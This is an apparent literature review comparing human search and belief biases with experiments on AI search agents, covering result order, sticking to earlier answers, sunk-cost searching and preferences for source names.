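A searcher's starting point also includes whatever the search engine puts first. In *Are People Biased in Their Use of Search Engines?*, Keane, O'Brien and Smyth (2008) had 30 science students answer 16 computing questions with what the students believed was Google, and secretly reversed the order of half the results lists. Google's top-ranked result received 70 per cent of first clicks in the normal order, but only 10 per cent at the bottom of a reversed list. The tenth-ranked result rose from 2 to 41 per cent when it appeared at the top.

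The students therefore strongly favored the top position even when it held the worst result, but they favored it more when it held the best. They could probably have told the best result from the worst, because 14 others who ranked shuffled results largely agreed with Google's order.

People may click the top result because they trust the engine's ranking, or because they take the first result that seems good enough (satisficing). Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues favoured trust as the explanation in *In Google we trust*, after an eye-tracking experiment in which students chose higher links even when the summaries were less relevant. Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski repeated that experiment with 25 students in Germany for *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*. Position still influenced where the students looked, but relevance decided what they clicked. The difference between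 the two studies could be chance, because so few students were split across three groups. Position does still attract attention. Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026) found in *An Eye Tracking Study* that the top left of the page remained the focus even when an AI-generated answer sat above the ordinary results.

In three online experiments with 3,196 people, Williams-Ceci, Macy and Naaman (2023), in *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results*, found that people clicked higher-ranked results more often but did not trust them more. Rank can still change what people conclude, since they mostly learn from the results they open. *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)* (2015) reports that biased rankings can shift the voting preferences of undecided voters by 20 per cent or more.

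Wang and Liu found no such effect among people who already had opinions, whose attitudes changed by similar amounts whether or not the pages were biased. The order did change what people clicked. When the first page put the opposing view on top, 91 per cent opened results on both sides, compared with 67 per cent when it put their own view on top. Order may matter most to people who have no view yet, or Wang and Liu may have weakened its effect by requiring everyone to open at least three results per search.

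### The same page in two orders

Xiao and Yu tested order in a separate set of worlds. In one, the question is who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. Three documents in the collection give the correct answer, Ines Ashdown, and two give Maren Morrow. The agent's first search always returns one document for each name and one irrelevant document. Only the order of the two documents that give a name changes. The agent has three tool calls in all, so after the first search it can open two documents, or open one and search again.

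Wrong answers rose in every model when the wrong document came first, by 7.6 to 66 points in the nine models with reliable data. The researchers also ran a version without search, giving the models all five relevant documents in full, with either a wrong or a right one first. In that version, the order barely changed the number of wrong answers, except in Qwen3-Next. The last two columns of the table cover only the runs with the wrong document first, about 200 per model.

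| Model | Rise in wrong answers when searching (points) | Rise with all evidence supplied (points) | Declined to choose when searching (%) | Runs that opened the right document | Wrong after opening it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 0.5 | 21 | 181 | 66 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 0.0 | 8 | 193 | 69 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 7.5 | 53 | 159 | 22 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | −1.0 | 41 | 198 | 41 |
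| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | 0.0 | 3 | 58 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 | 0.5 | 64 | 175 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5 | 0.0 | 67 | 190 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 0.0 | 14 | 165 | 34 |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 89 | 192 | 4 |

There are good reasons to be cautious about concluding that searching makes agents sensitive to order, although free looking seemed to matter in a similar way in the dot experiment. Xiao and Yu call the version without search a reference point, not a matched test.

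Most importantly, the two versions give the model different evidence. With all five documents, Ashdown leads by three to two. An agent that searches once and opens both candidates' documents has one document for each name and no obvious way to choose between them. In the Stellenbrook example, the wrong document is the symposium's bulletin and the right one is a set of recollections, so a sensible reader might prefer the wrong one. In a logged run, Haiku 4.5 opened both and declined to choose because the sources conflicted, which was reasonable given what it had seen. Much of the order effect may therefore come from agents using the first result to break ties. That is a weakness, but a smaller one than letting order outweigh better evidence.

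The measure also misses some of the effect of order when the model had all the evidence, because it counts only wrong answers, not cases where the model becomes unsure and declines to choose. Luna gave 141 correct answers with a right document first and 125 with a wrong one first, a fall of 8 points, and the lost answers became refusals. GLM-5's correct answers fell from 73 to 60 in the same way. The researchers also reshuffled the other documents between the two orders, so the first position alone may not explain these drops, but "no effect of order" is still too strong a description.

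Refusals affect the search results too. GLM-5 has the smallest order effect, at 7.6 points, but it chose a candidate in only about one run in nine, so the effect is large relative to the number of answers it gave. The size of the effect also depends on details of the set-up. Opus 5's effect was 7 and 36 points under two earlier versions of the interface and 26 under the final one. The estimate was positive for every model in every version, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

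A fairer comparison would give the model without search only the three documents on the first page, in both orders. If the order effect remained small, searching would probably explain the difference between the models, but if it grew, the cause would be having fewer documents.

The last two columns suggest two different habits. When the wrong document was listed first, Opus 5 opened the right one in only 58 of 200 runs. It never gave the wrong answer in those 58, but did so in 43 per cent of the other 142. That looks like satisficing, which means accepting the first adequate result and stopping there. MiniMax and Sol nearly always opened the right document but still usually answered with the name that had come first. Williams-Ceci and colleagues found a different pattern in people, who clicked top results more often but didn't trust them more. The two models' behaviour may be closer to trust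 in the ranking, or they may have kept the first answer they read because the second document gave them no reason to switch.

Agents do not always open the first result, however. In a smaller experiment with about 25 questions per model, Pagadala and colleagues placed a page containing the answer at the top of the first results, and the agents opened a decisive source in 36 to 46 per cent of runs. The questions were much harder than Xiao and Yu's, and a page that answers a complicated question may not look relevant from its title and preview.

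Order can also carry information. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026), agents picked four song titles from a list of 48, read the lyrics and decided which songs to recommend. All the agents in this comparison could see how many recommendations each song already had. In 12 of 13 models, sorting the list by that number moved recommendations further from the agents' independent judgements than a random order did. The instructions told the agents what the order meant, so a high position was also a reminder that others had recommended the song. A search engine's ranking also carries information, since it usually reflects relevance. Xiao and Yu's agents had no way to know that the order of the results on their page carried none.

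## Sticking to an earlier choice

By the tenth step of a search, an agent's context holds its earlier queries, guesses and half-finished answers. In the article-choice experiments, people who were more committed to their view showed more bias. If commitment works the same way in agents, an agent's own early mistake could keep biasing its search even after it finds contrary evidence.

### Free choice and piecemeal reading in people

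To study the effect of free choice, psychologists ask people to write an essay against their own view. They order some people to write it and tell others that the choice is theirs, then ask everyone for their attitude. *Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) reports that decades of research show attitudes moving towards the essay's position more, or only, when people believe they chose to write it. According to dissonance theory, people who obeyed an order can attribute the essay to the order, while people who chose freely have to reconcile it with their beliefs. Daryl Bem's self-perception theory explains the result without assuming any discomfort. It holds that people work out what they think partly by looking at what they have done, and that they learn more from an act they chose than from one they were ordered to do.

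The evidence on free choice is weaker than that summary suggests. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories for *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*. People who wrote an essay against their own view ended up with different attitudes from people who wrote a neutral essay, but stressing their freedom to choose made no significant difference.

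People also seem to become more biased after a decision when they see information one piece at a time. In *Confirmation Bias in Sequential Information Search After Preliminary Decisions* (Jonas, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, 2001), people who were offered items one at a time after a preliminary decision favoured their own side even more than people who chose from the usual full list. A further experiment showed that the increase came from seeing the items one by one rather than from reading each item before choosing the next. Jonas and colleagues proposed that the one-by-one format keeps drawing people's attention back to their decision, which makes them more committed to it, and their last two experiments supported this explanation.

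A search agent also receives information a piece at a time, often with its current answer still in its context. If the explanation for people also applies to agents, an agent should be more biased when it has to restate its best answer before each query, and less biased when it sees every available title at once. Xiao and Yu found a small effect, but their agents stated a hypothesis only once and had no basis for it, so the result does not test this prediction.

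### GPT-4o's essays about Putin

Lehr and colleagues ran the essay experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4o through the ordinary ChatGPT website. In their first study, GPT-4o wrote 50 essays in favour of Vladimir Putin, 50 against him and 50 on an unrelated topic, the normal distribution. The researchers then told the model they were moving on to a separate task, and asked it to ignore the essay and use its broad knowledge to rate Putin on four questions with seven-point scales. It rated him much higher after a favourable essay than after an unrelated one, and much lower after a critical one.

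The second study, with 900 conversations, varied whether GPT-4o had a choice of essay. In half of the conversations, the researchers ordered it to write a particular essay. In the other half, they told it that it could choose freely but that they already had more essays of one kind, so the other kind would be more useful. Experimenters use the same wording to steer human participants while leaving them a sense of choice. The table gives GPT-4o's average rating of Putin in standard deviations from the overall average.

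| Essay | Ordered | "Freely chosen" |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Unrelated | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

Ratings after favourable and critical essays differed by 1.76 under orders and by 2.32 with the appearance of choice, so about three-quarters of the larger gap was there without any choice. Choice increased the shift by similar amounts in both directions, adding 0.29 to the rise after favourable essays and 0.27 to the fall after critical ones, relative to the unrelated essay. The remaining quarter therefore doesn't look like an accident of one condition.

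To test whether GPT-4o simply wrote more persuasive essays when it could choose, Lehr and colleagues had another model, Claude 3.5, rate 600 essays for quality and for how positive they were about Putin. Controlling for these ratings barely changed the effect of choice. They conclude that GPT-4o has a "functional analog" of a self, though they think it most likely mimics human behaviour and do not claim it is conscious.

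They also describe the effects as far larger than those in people, but this comparison is misleading. An effect size is a difference divided by the spread of the scores. Scores from repeated conversations with one model presumably vary much less than scores from people with different opinions of Putin, so the same difference gives a larger effect size.

In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* (2025), Cummins, Elson and Hussey object that any text in the context influences what a model writes next, whoever wrote it. They repeated the first study three times. In some conversations GPT-4o wrote the essay, and in others the user's message contained a finished one. The ratings shifted towards the essay in both cases. This happened on the ChatGPT website, through OpenAI's programming interface, and when the researchers supplied the whole conversation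 as a single text with labels showing who wrote each part.

This is good evidence that the model does not need to have written the essay for the effect to appear. It is weaker evidence that authorship makes no difference, because the effect could still be larger in one condition than in the other. More importantly, Cummins and colleagues did not repeat the second study, so their results do not explain the effect of choice. They suggest, but did not test, that this effect may come from a small change of wording, which often alters a model's output. That is plausible, since the two versions of the request differed in several ways besides choice.

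In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) deny that they attributed human experience to the model. They also present new data that they say invalidate the evidence in the letter. To show that authorship matters, such data would need to compare the same essay under both authors and find a larger shift when the model had written it. Even that would not show that GPT-4o has anything like a self.

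A simpler explanation covers both the essay effect and the effect of choice. In human writing, someone who volunteers to praise a politician usually likes that politician, while someone ordered to do so may not. A model that continues a text as its apparent author would is therefore expected to rate Putin higher after a "chosen" essay praising him than after an assigned one. This is close to Bem's theory, except that the model would infer a writer's views from the text and would not need to regard that writer as itself.

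GPT-4o may also have recognised the experiment, which is famous and uses standard wording. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports a case of such recognition in Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which a group unanimously gives a wrong answer to an easy visual question. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B conformed to the group only when the instructions named the experiment. Two Llama models did not conform in either case. Repeating the Putin study with an unfamiliar task and new wording would show whether GPT-4o was reproducing a pattern from its training data.

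### Hiding a model's first answer

People cannot forget an answer on request, so an experimenter cannot easily tell whether someone keeps an answer because they still believe it or because they remember giving it. With a language model, the experimenter can delete the answer from the context. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) used this method to separate the two explanations in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*.

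The researchers mainly tested Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, on 2,000 questions about the latitude of cities. Each question offered two answers, and the model got about three-quarters of them right. The researchers calculated its confidence from the probabilities it gave to each answer. They then asked the question again, either with the first answer visible or with "xx" in its place. They also added advice from a fictional second model, which agreed, disagreed or gave no answer, and stated how accurate that model was. Because they had invented the adviser, they could vary its answer and accuracy freely.

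Gemma changed its first answer in 32.5 per cent of cases when that answer was hidden and in 13.1 per cent when it was visible. When the adviser gave no answer, Gemma never changed a visible first answer. Seeing its first answer also raised Gemma's confidence by about 21 percentage points, although this gave it no new information. When the first answer was hidden and the adviser gave no answer, Gemma's average confidence almost exactly matched its accuracy.

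Yet Gemma also overreacted to disagreement. Suppose a model has confidence *p* in its answer, and an adviser with accuracy *a* picks the other one. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence should become

p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a]

If a model is 80 per cent confident in its answer (p = 0.8) and receives opposing advice that is 70 per cent accurate (a = 0.7), its confidence should fall to 63 per cent, so it should keep its answer. When Gemma's first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence on average 2.58 times as far as it should have. In this example, a drop 2.58 times as large would take confidence to about 37 per cent, and the model would switch. Gemma gave supporting advice close to the right weight (1.1 times the ideal).

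The same rule implies that a model should keep its answer whenever its confidence is higher than the adviser's accuracy. The table compares this threshold with the confidence at which Gemma kept a hidden answer half the time.

| Adviser's accuracy | Confidence needed to keep the answer, ideal | Confidence needed, Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

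An adviser with 50 per cent accuracy is only guessing, so its disagreement should make no difference. But Gemma often changed answers in which it had 75 per cent confidence because such an adviser disagreed.

Other models also tended to keep an answer they could see, as the table shows for cases in which the adviser disagreed.

| Model | Changed a hidden answer (%) | Changed a visible answer (%) |
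|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0 | 39.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8 | 39.2 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9 | 83.8 |
| o1-preview | 81.8 | 36.2 |

GPT-4o also stuck to its earlier answer until something contradicted it, although it looks like an exception. When the adviser gave no answer, it changed only 0.7 per cent of the answers it could see, compared with 35.2 per cent of those hidden from it.

Seeing its first answer can improve a model's judgement, because overconfidence in that answer offsets the model's overreaction to disagreement. After opposing advice, Gemma 3 27B's confidence was 34 percentage points too low when its first answer was hidden, but within 1 point of the ideal when the answer was visible. Making a model less likely to stick to its first answer could therefore make it abandon correct answers too easily when it meets disagreement.

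Defence motivation cannot explain this combination, because these models gave opposing advice too much weight. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the models did not show confirmation bias in this setting, and suggest that training on human preferences may have made them defer too much to criticism.

### Whether ownership made the difference

Kumaran and colleagues also examined why a visible answer had so much influence. The model was not simply copying it without reconsidering the question. They asked which of two numbers was even, a question the model always got right, and sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong one. It changed 74.5 per cent of the wrong answers and 8.8 per cent of the right ones. The influence also did not seem to come from models relying more on text in the context than on parametric knowledge, because the bias was just as strong with 400 invented cities whose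 latitudes were all in the context.

In the most telling experiment, Kumaran and colleagues told the model that the original answer came from another model of similar size. The model then changed the answer in 33.2 per cent of cases when the answer was visible and 31.3 per cent when it was hidden, so the bias toward keeping a visible answer had disappeared. They attribute the bias to a drive for self-consistency.

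This result counts against a strong version of Cummins and colleagues' argument, in which a model cannot meaningfully distinguish its own text from anyone else's, because Gemma evidently used the information about whose answer it was. The behaviour is also hard to defend as good reasoning. A model's own earlier answer gives it no new information, while an answer from a different model is a second opinion and deserves some weight, yet Gemma gave more weight to its own.

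However, the new instructions also included a warning that the other model's accuracy was unknown, and the original instructions had no similar warning about Gemma's own answer. Gemma may have ignored the other model's answer because of that warning. A fairer test would state the same accuracy for Gemma and the other model.

Other experiments suggest that a model's later answers can stay consistent with an earlier answer it did not choose. *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) tested 22 open models on pairs of yes-or-no questions, such as whether chess is a sport and whether chess is mainly a hobby. Armstrong wrote either "Yes" or "No" into the model's own turn as the first answer, then measured how this changed the probability of each answer to the next question. The two conversations differed only in that word, so it must have caused any difference in the probabilities.

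The forced answer influenced the next one in every model, and Armstrong traced how. A model represents each word it reads as a long list of numbers, which it uses in later calculations. Subtracting the list for "No" from the list for "Yes" gives a direction, a pattern of changes to those numbers. The direction was similar across topics as different as foods and social groups. Removing this one shared direction left at most 17 per cent of the influence in any model, while removing a random direction from the instruction-tuned models left at least 75 per cent.

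The models did not choose their first answers, so free choice played no part here. The influence was not always towards consistency. In one small Qwen model, a push in the "Yes" direction moved the next answer towards "No" for 96 per cent of questions. The main instructions asked the models to answer as a randomly selected adult taking a survey. In that role, an earlier answer is evidence about the person the model is playing, so some of the influence is reasonable.

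In *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, Zhuang, Cao and colleagues studied how agents describe two candidates after one has been chosen. The candidates had equal numbers of good, bad and neutral traits. All 19 models, run 50 times each, described the rejected candidate's neutral traits unfavourably, and most described the chosen candidate's neutrally or favourably. The bias grew when the wording suggested that the agent was in control, which resembles the effect of choice on GPT-4o. But one agent made the decision, and a separate agent received it with the candidates' details and described them. A record of a decision may therefore be enough to slant another agent's later description.

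Their memory test found a similar bias. Models chose between options with ten features each and then had to match each feature to its option. They were more likely to credit a good feature to the option they had chosen, even though the correct list was still in their context. The bias was generally smaller in larger models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant bias.

### Agents on a dead-end path

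None of these experiments involved searching. Xiao and Yu tested whether an agent abandons an unproductive search, using another set of invented worlds. One question is which organisation the curator of the Norwick Trials founded. Four documents together show that the curator came from a certain delegation, that Dagny Hollman led it, that Hollman left to start an organisation in Harrowgate in 1951, and that this organisation was Cobalt Laboratories, which is the answer. Another trail starts with the organising committee and leads to Meridian Analytics, an organisation that has nothing to do with the question.

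The researchers gave each agent a fabricated record of ten searches it had supposedly made along the dead-end trail and told it to continue. The agent then had 12 tool calls of its own. The researchers counted a change of strategy if at least one of the agent's own searches returned mostly documents from the productive trail.

Any long history could distract an agent, so other runs used a neutral history of irrelevant documents, with the same number of searches and almost the same length. With no history at all, every model found the productive trail every time. The table shows the results for each kind of history. The last column comes from a separate comparison, in which the agent read a summary of the dead-end work that described it as either the agent's own work or a previous assistant's notes. A positive figure means agents changed strategy more often when the work was described as someone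 else's, as commitment to one's own work would predict.

| Model | Changed strategy after neutral history (%) | After dead-end history (%) | Extra changes when the work was someone else's (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 87.0 | 23.5 | −8.0 |
| GLM-5 | 100 | 82.6 | −3.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 85.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 92.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 92.5 | −0.5 |
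| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 93.3 | −1.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 95.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100 | 96.4 | +2.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100 | 100 | −0.5 |

Qwen3-Next was by far the worst affected, and two dead-end searches were enough to cause a large drop. The length of the history accounts for only 13 of the 76.5 points the model lost. Seven other models lost between 3.6 and 17.4 points, and MiniMax lost none. But MiniMax was among the models most affected by wrong hints and by the order of results, so resistance to one kind of bad start does little to predict resistance to another.

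Xiao and Yu call this a sunk-cost effect, after people's tendency to continue with something because they have already put effort into it. There are two simpler possible explanations. The agents were told to continue from where they left off, and only the dead-end history gave them a clear trail to continue, so some may have been following the instruction. An agent could also have stopped searching too soon. The measure counts only searches, so an agent that accepted Meridian Analytics and answered at once would appear to have stuck to its strategy.

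Another of their experiments suggests that stopping early matters for Qwen3-Next. The agents ran their own searches, but the search engine steered the first five towards the dead end and then worked normally. Qwen3-Next made a sixth search in only 25 of 200 runs, and changed strategy in 24 of those. Opus 5 made a sixth search in 199 runs, and changed strategy in 85 per cent of them. So Qwen3-Next usually carried an early error into its answer by ending the search. The 25 runs in which it continued may have been unusual, though, and the experiment had no neutral version for comparison.

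The comparison of owners found no detectable effect in any model. For eight of the ten models in that comparison, the data were precise enough to rule out a difference of more than five points. But most of these models nearly always changed strategy, so there was little for ownership to affect. Qwen3-Next had the most room for an effect, and it changed strategy less often when the work was someone else's. This is the opposite of what commitment would predict, although the difference could be chance.

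### Commitment to the self or continuation of the context

Only the context marks an earlier answer as the language model's own, through a turn marker or a phrase such as "your original answer". Showing that an effect comes from the context therefore does not rule out an effect of ownership. The useful test is whether text influences the model more when the context presents it as the model's own.

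The evidence so far suggests that who made the earlier choice does not affect how agents search. Dead-end work influenced agents about equally whoever had supposedly done it. Pagadala and colleagues similarly found that wrong answers had the same average influence whether they came from the user or the agent, once the wording matched. Agents seem to continue whatever line of search they are given, much as they adopt a hint.

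For short answers, the bias in some models probably depends partly on whether the answer is the model's own. Gemma's bias disappeared when the answer belonged to another model, and the warning about accuracy may not explain all of that. People usually stand by the answers they give, so a model trained on their writing could learn to do the same. This would not apply to a list of searches, which makes no claim to stand by.

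Even a real effect of ownership could be a form of continuation, because a model may have learned that speakers tend to agree with themselves and so keep any speaker it writes for consistent. To test whether a model is instead committed to itself, researchers could have it take over as another named assistant that has already given a wrong answer. The model should defend that answer as firmly as its own if it keeps any speaker consistent, but drop it more readily if it is committed to itself. Armstrong's results favour the first outcome, since forced answers influenced models even when they were playing a survey respondent.

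A test on search agents should use the same wrong answer, with the same stated accuracy, in every run. It should vary only who supposedly gave the answer and whether they chose it or were assigned it. It should measure how often the agent opens counter-evidence, using a model that opens it only some of the time. Commitment to the self predicts that agents will open the least counter-evidence when they freely chose the answer themselves. If neither ownership nor choice makes a difference, continuation is the better explanation.

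Armstrong's method could also test whether a model's own "Yes" influences it through the same mechanism as a "Yes" from the user or another assistant. If removing the direction inside the model for its own "Yes" removed the influence of all three, they would share a mechanism. If it removed only the influence of the model's own answers, those would have a separate mechanism, which would be the best evidence yet for something like commitment.

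## Preferences for particular sources

People often know who published an article before they know what it argues, and they use the publisher's name to predict the content. For example, a conservative American may see the Fox News logo and expect to agree with the story. A search agent also sees web addresses and publishers' names on a results page, so it could choose sources by name.

### The same headline under different logos

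Iyengar and Hahn, in *Red Media, Blue Media*, measured how much a news organization's logo affects which stories people choose. In spring 2006 they showed 1,023 registered American voters real headlines on six subjects, four at a time, and asked which report they wanted to read. For 772 of the voters, each headline carried the logo of Fox News, CNN, the BBC or the American public broadcaster NPR. The other 251 saw no logos. The researchers matched logos to headlines at random, so differences between the stories could not explain a preference for one logo.

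Republicans favoured stories with the Fox logo and picked a given CNN or NPR story only about 10 per cent of the time. Democrats avoided Fox about as strongly as Republicans avoided CNN and NPR, but had no clear favourite among the other sources. Even for stories about travel and sport, the Fox logo nearly doubled the rate at which Republicans picked a story.

Iyengar and Hahn's published coefficients suggest that the divide is about as large for travel stories as for political news. Each step towards the conservative end of their ideology scale multiplied the odds of choosing a Fox story over a CNN one by about 1.9 for politics, 2.0 for the Iraq war and 2.0 for travel. They describe the divide as considerably larger for political news, but they base this on test statistics, which depend on the precision of an estimate as well as its size. A travel story rarely challenges anyone's politics,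 so avoiding disagreement probably doesn't fully explain the divide.

### Discomfort or trust

People may avoid opposing outlets to escape discomfort, as dissonance theory holds, or because they take agreement with their own views as a sign of accuracy, which can be a reasonable inference.

Suppose a reader is 80 per cent sure of a claim and comes across an unfamiliar outlet. The outlet is equally likely to be reliable, meaning right nine times in ten, or no better than a coin toss. A reliable outlet would endorse the claim with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and an unreliable one with probability 0.5. The reader's estimate that the outlet is reliable, which started at 50 per cent, should therefore change as follows:

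if it endorses the claim: 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.50) ≈ 60%

if it rejects the claim: 0.26 / (0.26 + 0.50) ≈ 34%

This reasoning is sound if the reader has good grounds for being 80 per cent sure, but if the claim is false, it leads the reader to trust the wrong outlets.

Metzger, Hartsell and Flanagin (2015), in *Cognitive Dissonance or Credibility?*, measured both discomfort and trust. They showed each of 2,146 American adults one story on one news site, then asked how uncomfortable it made them, how credible the site was and how likely they would be to choose that site in future. The table gives the average answers of people with a party allegiance, on scales from 1 to 5.

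| | Opposing site | Agreeing site | Balanced site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discomfort | 2.92 | 2.36 | 2.58 |
| Credibility | 2.31 | 3.05 | 3.14 |
| Likelihood of choosing it again | 1.70 | 2.52 | 2.34 |

Balanced sites caused people more discomfort than sites that agreed with them, but people were about equally willing to return to both (the difference between 2.52 and 2.34 was not significant). Willingness to return was more closely related to a site's credibility than to the discomfort it caused.

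Metzger and colleagues claim too much when they say their results refute the dissonance explanation. Three of their nine discomfort questions asked whether people agreed with the story, enjoyed it or liked the site, so the scale partly measured disapproval. People may also have called an opposing site unreliable because it made them uncomfortable. Finally, the participants did not choose what to read, and choice is important in dissonance theory.

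A stronger test changes what people believe about a single outlet. Chopra, Haaland and Roth (2024), in *The Demand for News*, used two real *Boston Herald* articles about a bill to raise the minimum wage. A nonpartisan government report estimated that the bill would lift 900,000 people out of poverty and cost 1.4 million jobs. One article gave both figures, and the other gave only the job losses, which suited Republicans. The researchers told each voter about one of the articles and then offered them a newsletter of the paper's stories. A similar experiment on a Republican health plan made the paper look biased to the left. The table shows how apparent bias changed the share of people who signed up. That share was 18 to 19 per cent in the two unbiased groups for which the researchers give a figure.

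| Voters | Paper looked right-wing (points) | Paper looked left-wing (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Trump voters | +0.5 | −5.2 |
| Biden voters | −8.6 | −2.6 |

Both groups rated the newsletter as less accurate when it looked biased, whichever way it leaned. Yet only bias against their own side clearly put them off, whereas a concern for accuracy alone should have made them avoid both kinds. Bias in their favour did not attract them, however, which suggests that accuracy also mattered. Chopra and colleagues estimate that the wish for accuracy and the wish for confirmation were about equally important.

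The evidence is clearer for Biden voters. The two biases were measured in separate experiments on different issues, and for Trump voters the 5.7-point gap between them could plausibly be due to chance. The results also don't show whether people seek confirmation to avoid discomfort or because they enjoy being agreed with.

People can trust like-minded others even on subjects unrelated to what they agree about. In *Epistemic spillovers* (2019), Marks, Copland and colleagues let participants learn other people's political opinions and how well those people sorted shapes. The task was to sort 204 coloured shapes into "blaps" and "not blaps", a category the researchers had made up (*Would You Go to a Republican Doctor*, New York Times, 2018). Participants could earn money for correct answers and choose whose advice to hear. They wrongly concluded that people who shared their politics were better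 at sorting shapes, and sought their advice even when others were more accurate. The result held in two separate samples. A wish to avoid discomfort is a poor explanation, because sorting shapes didn't challenge anyone's politics.

### Which names language models prefer

Khan and colleagues tested whether language models prefer particular news outlets. They gave 12 models pairs of stories with the same content under different outlets' names, and asked which story better met journalistic standards. A model that ignored the names would pick each outlet about 50 per cent of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1-Mini, the outlets' rates varied around that figure with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points. DeepSeek-Llama, a small model, had the weakest preferences, with a standard deviation of 4 points.

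A model that always followed one fixed ranking would score about 29 points. GPT-4.1-Mini reached that level when the researchers asked it to rank the outlets with no stories attached. So asking a model which sources it prefers can exaggerate how much those preferences affect its choices.

Some of the preferences made sense. When the researchers attached journal names to papers, models picked the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 96 per cent of comparisons for health papers but only 19 per cent for papers on computer vision. The models also relied on recognising a source's name. GPT-4.1-Nano picked the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80 per cent of the time when it was identified by its full name, but 53 per cent of the time when it was identified by its social media handle.

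In a more realistic task, models chose among real articles on 3,855 events. The articles came from AllSides, which presents left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same event. The researchers hid the outlets' names, showed them or swapped them between articles. Showing the names changed the choices substantially, and most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. The models still picked right-leaning articles when these carried the names of left-leaning or centrist outlets, so the name often mattered more than the slant of the text. Telling the models to ignore their preconceptions about outlets made little difference and sometimes strengthened the preference.

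### Choosing products, hotels and papers

Whereas Khan and colleagues gave their models the articles, Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, studied 12 models that searched the web themselves, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. The agents handled 4,822 requests for products, places to stay and academic papers. To compare sites fairly, the researchers paired items from different sites that met the same requirements. They also showed each results list in every rotation so that no site gained from its position.

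From these pairs they estimated a rating β for each site, with the average site at 0, and converted it into a preference score:

score = (e^β − 1) / (e^β + 1 + ν e^(β/2))

Here ν reflects how often the agent, given two items, selects both or neither. A score of 0.10 means that the agent is expected to select the site's items 10 percentage points more often than comparable items from an average site.

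Every model preferred some sites and avoided others in all three areas, and these preferences were largely the same across models. All 12 preferred Walmart, with scores of 11 to 25 points. Ten preferred Booking.com, and half avoided Expedia.

These preferences could outweigh the user's requirements. Song and colleagues looked at pairs of items in which one met one fewer requirement than the other and the agent selected only one. When the worse item came from a preferred site and the better one from an avoided site, the typical agent chose the worse item 68 per cent of the time. The figure was 19 per cent when the agent had no clear preference for either site, and 2 per cent when the better item came from the preferred site and the worse one from the avoided site.

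The 68 per cent alone doesn't prove that the name was responsible, because items from preferred sites may have been better in ways the listed requirements missed. To isolate the name's effect, the researchers kept each item's text and changed only the site shown. The table shows how much more often agents chose an item when it carried a preferred site's name instead of an avoided one's.

| Type of item | Smallest increase (points) | Median of the 12 models | Largest increase |
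|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 19.2 | 40.0 | 64.7 |
| Places to stay | 2.5 | 11.5 | 24.1 |
| Academic papers | 8.8 | 13.8 | 21.4 |

If an agent always picks one of two items, a 40-point increase means it chooses the preferred name 70 per cent of the time. The effect was smaller in full results lists, where revealing names and addresses that the researchers had hidden raised the scores of preferred sites by 5.8 points on average and lowered those of avoided sites by 5.9.

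Song and colleagues also showed that training can create such a preference. They trained three small models to choose the better of two products from invented shops, then tested them on equally good products. If a shop's name had been on the better product in 80 per cent of the training examples, the models chose that shop 70 to 75 per cent of the time. If it had been on the better product in only 20 per cent, they chose it 25 to 29 per cent of the time.

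Agents also used the shop's name to fill in missing facts. Some justified choosing an item with no listed price by reasoning that the shop was usually cheap. Adding the same suitable price to both products reduced the preference for the favoured shop in all five models tested, by 3 to 28 points. The agents treated the name as evidence of quality, which resembles the trust explanation in people. But their trust came from the site's reputation or past record, and the experiment didn't link it to whether the site agreed with them.

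### Agents told to be partisans

Borah, Houalla and Mihalcea (2025), in *Mind the (Belief) Gap*, adapted Marks and colleagues' experiment for GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, three older models. They told each agent to assume it was a Democrat or a Republican. The agent then learned about four advisers. Each adviser agreed with the agent's assigned politics 80 or 20 per cent of the time, and was right about a made-up sentence pattern 80 or 50 per cent of the time.

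Given a choice between a like-minded adviser who was right half the time and an opposing one who was right 80 per cent of the time, GPT-3.5 chose the like-minded adviser in 72 per cent of cases, Qwen2.5 in 83 per cent and Llama 3 in 89 per cent.

The agents may have had trouble telling which adviser was more accurate. If they saw five answers from each adviser, the worse adviser would do at least as well as the better one about 24 per cent of the time by chance. That is too rare to explain the results by itself, but political agreement was also much easier to notice than accuracy.

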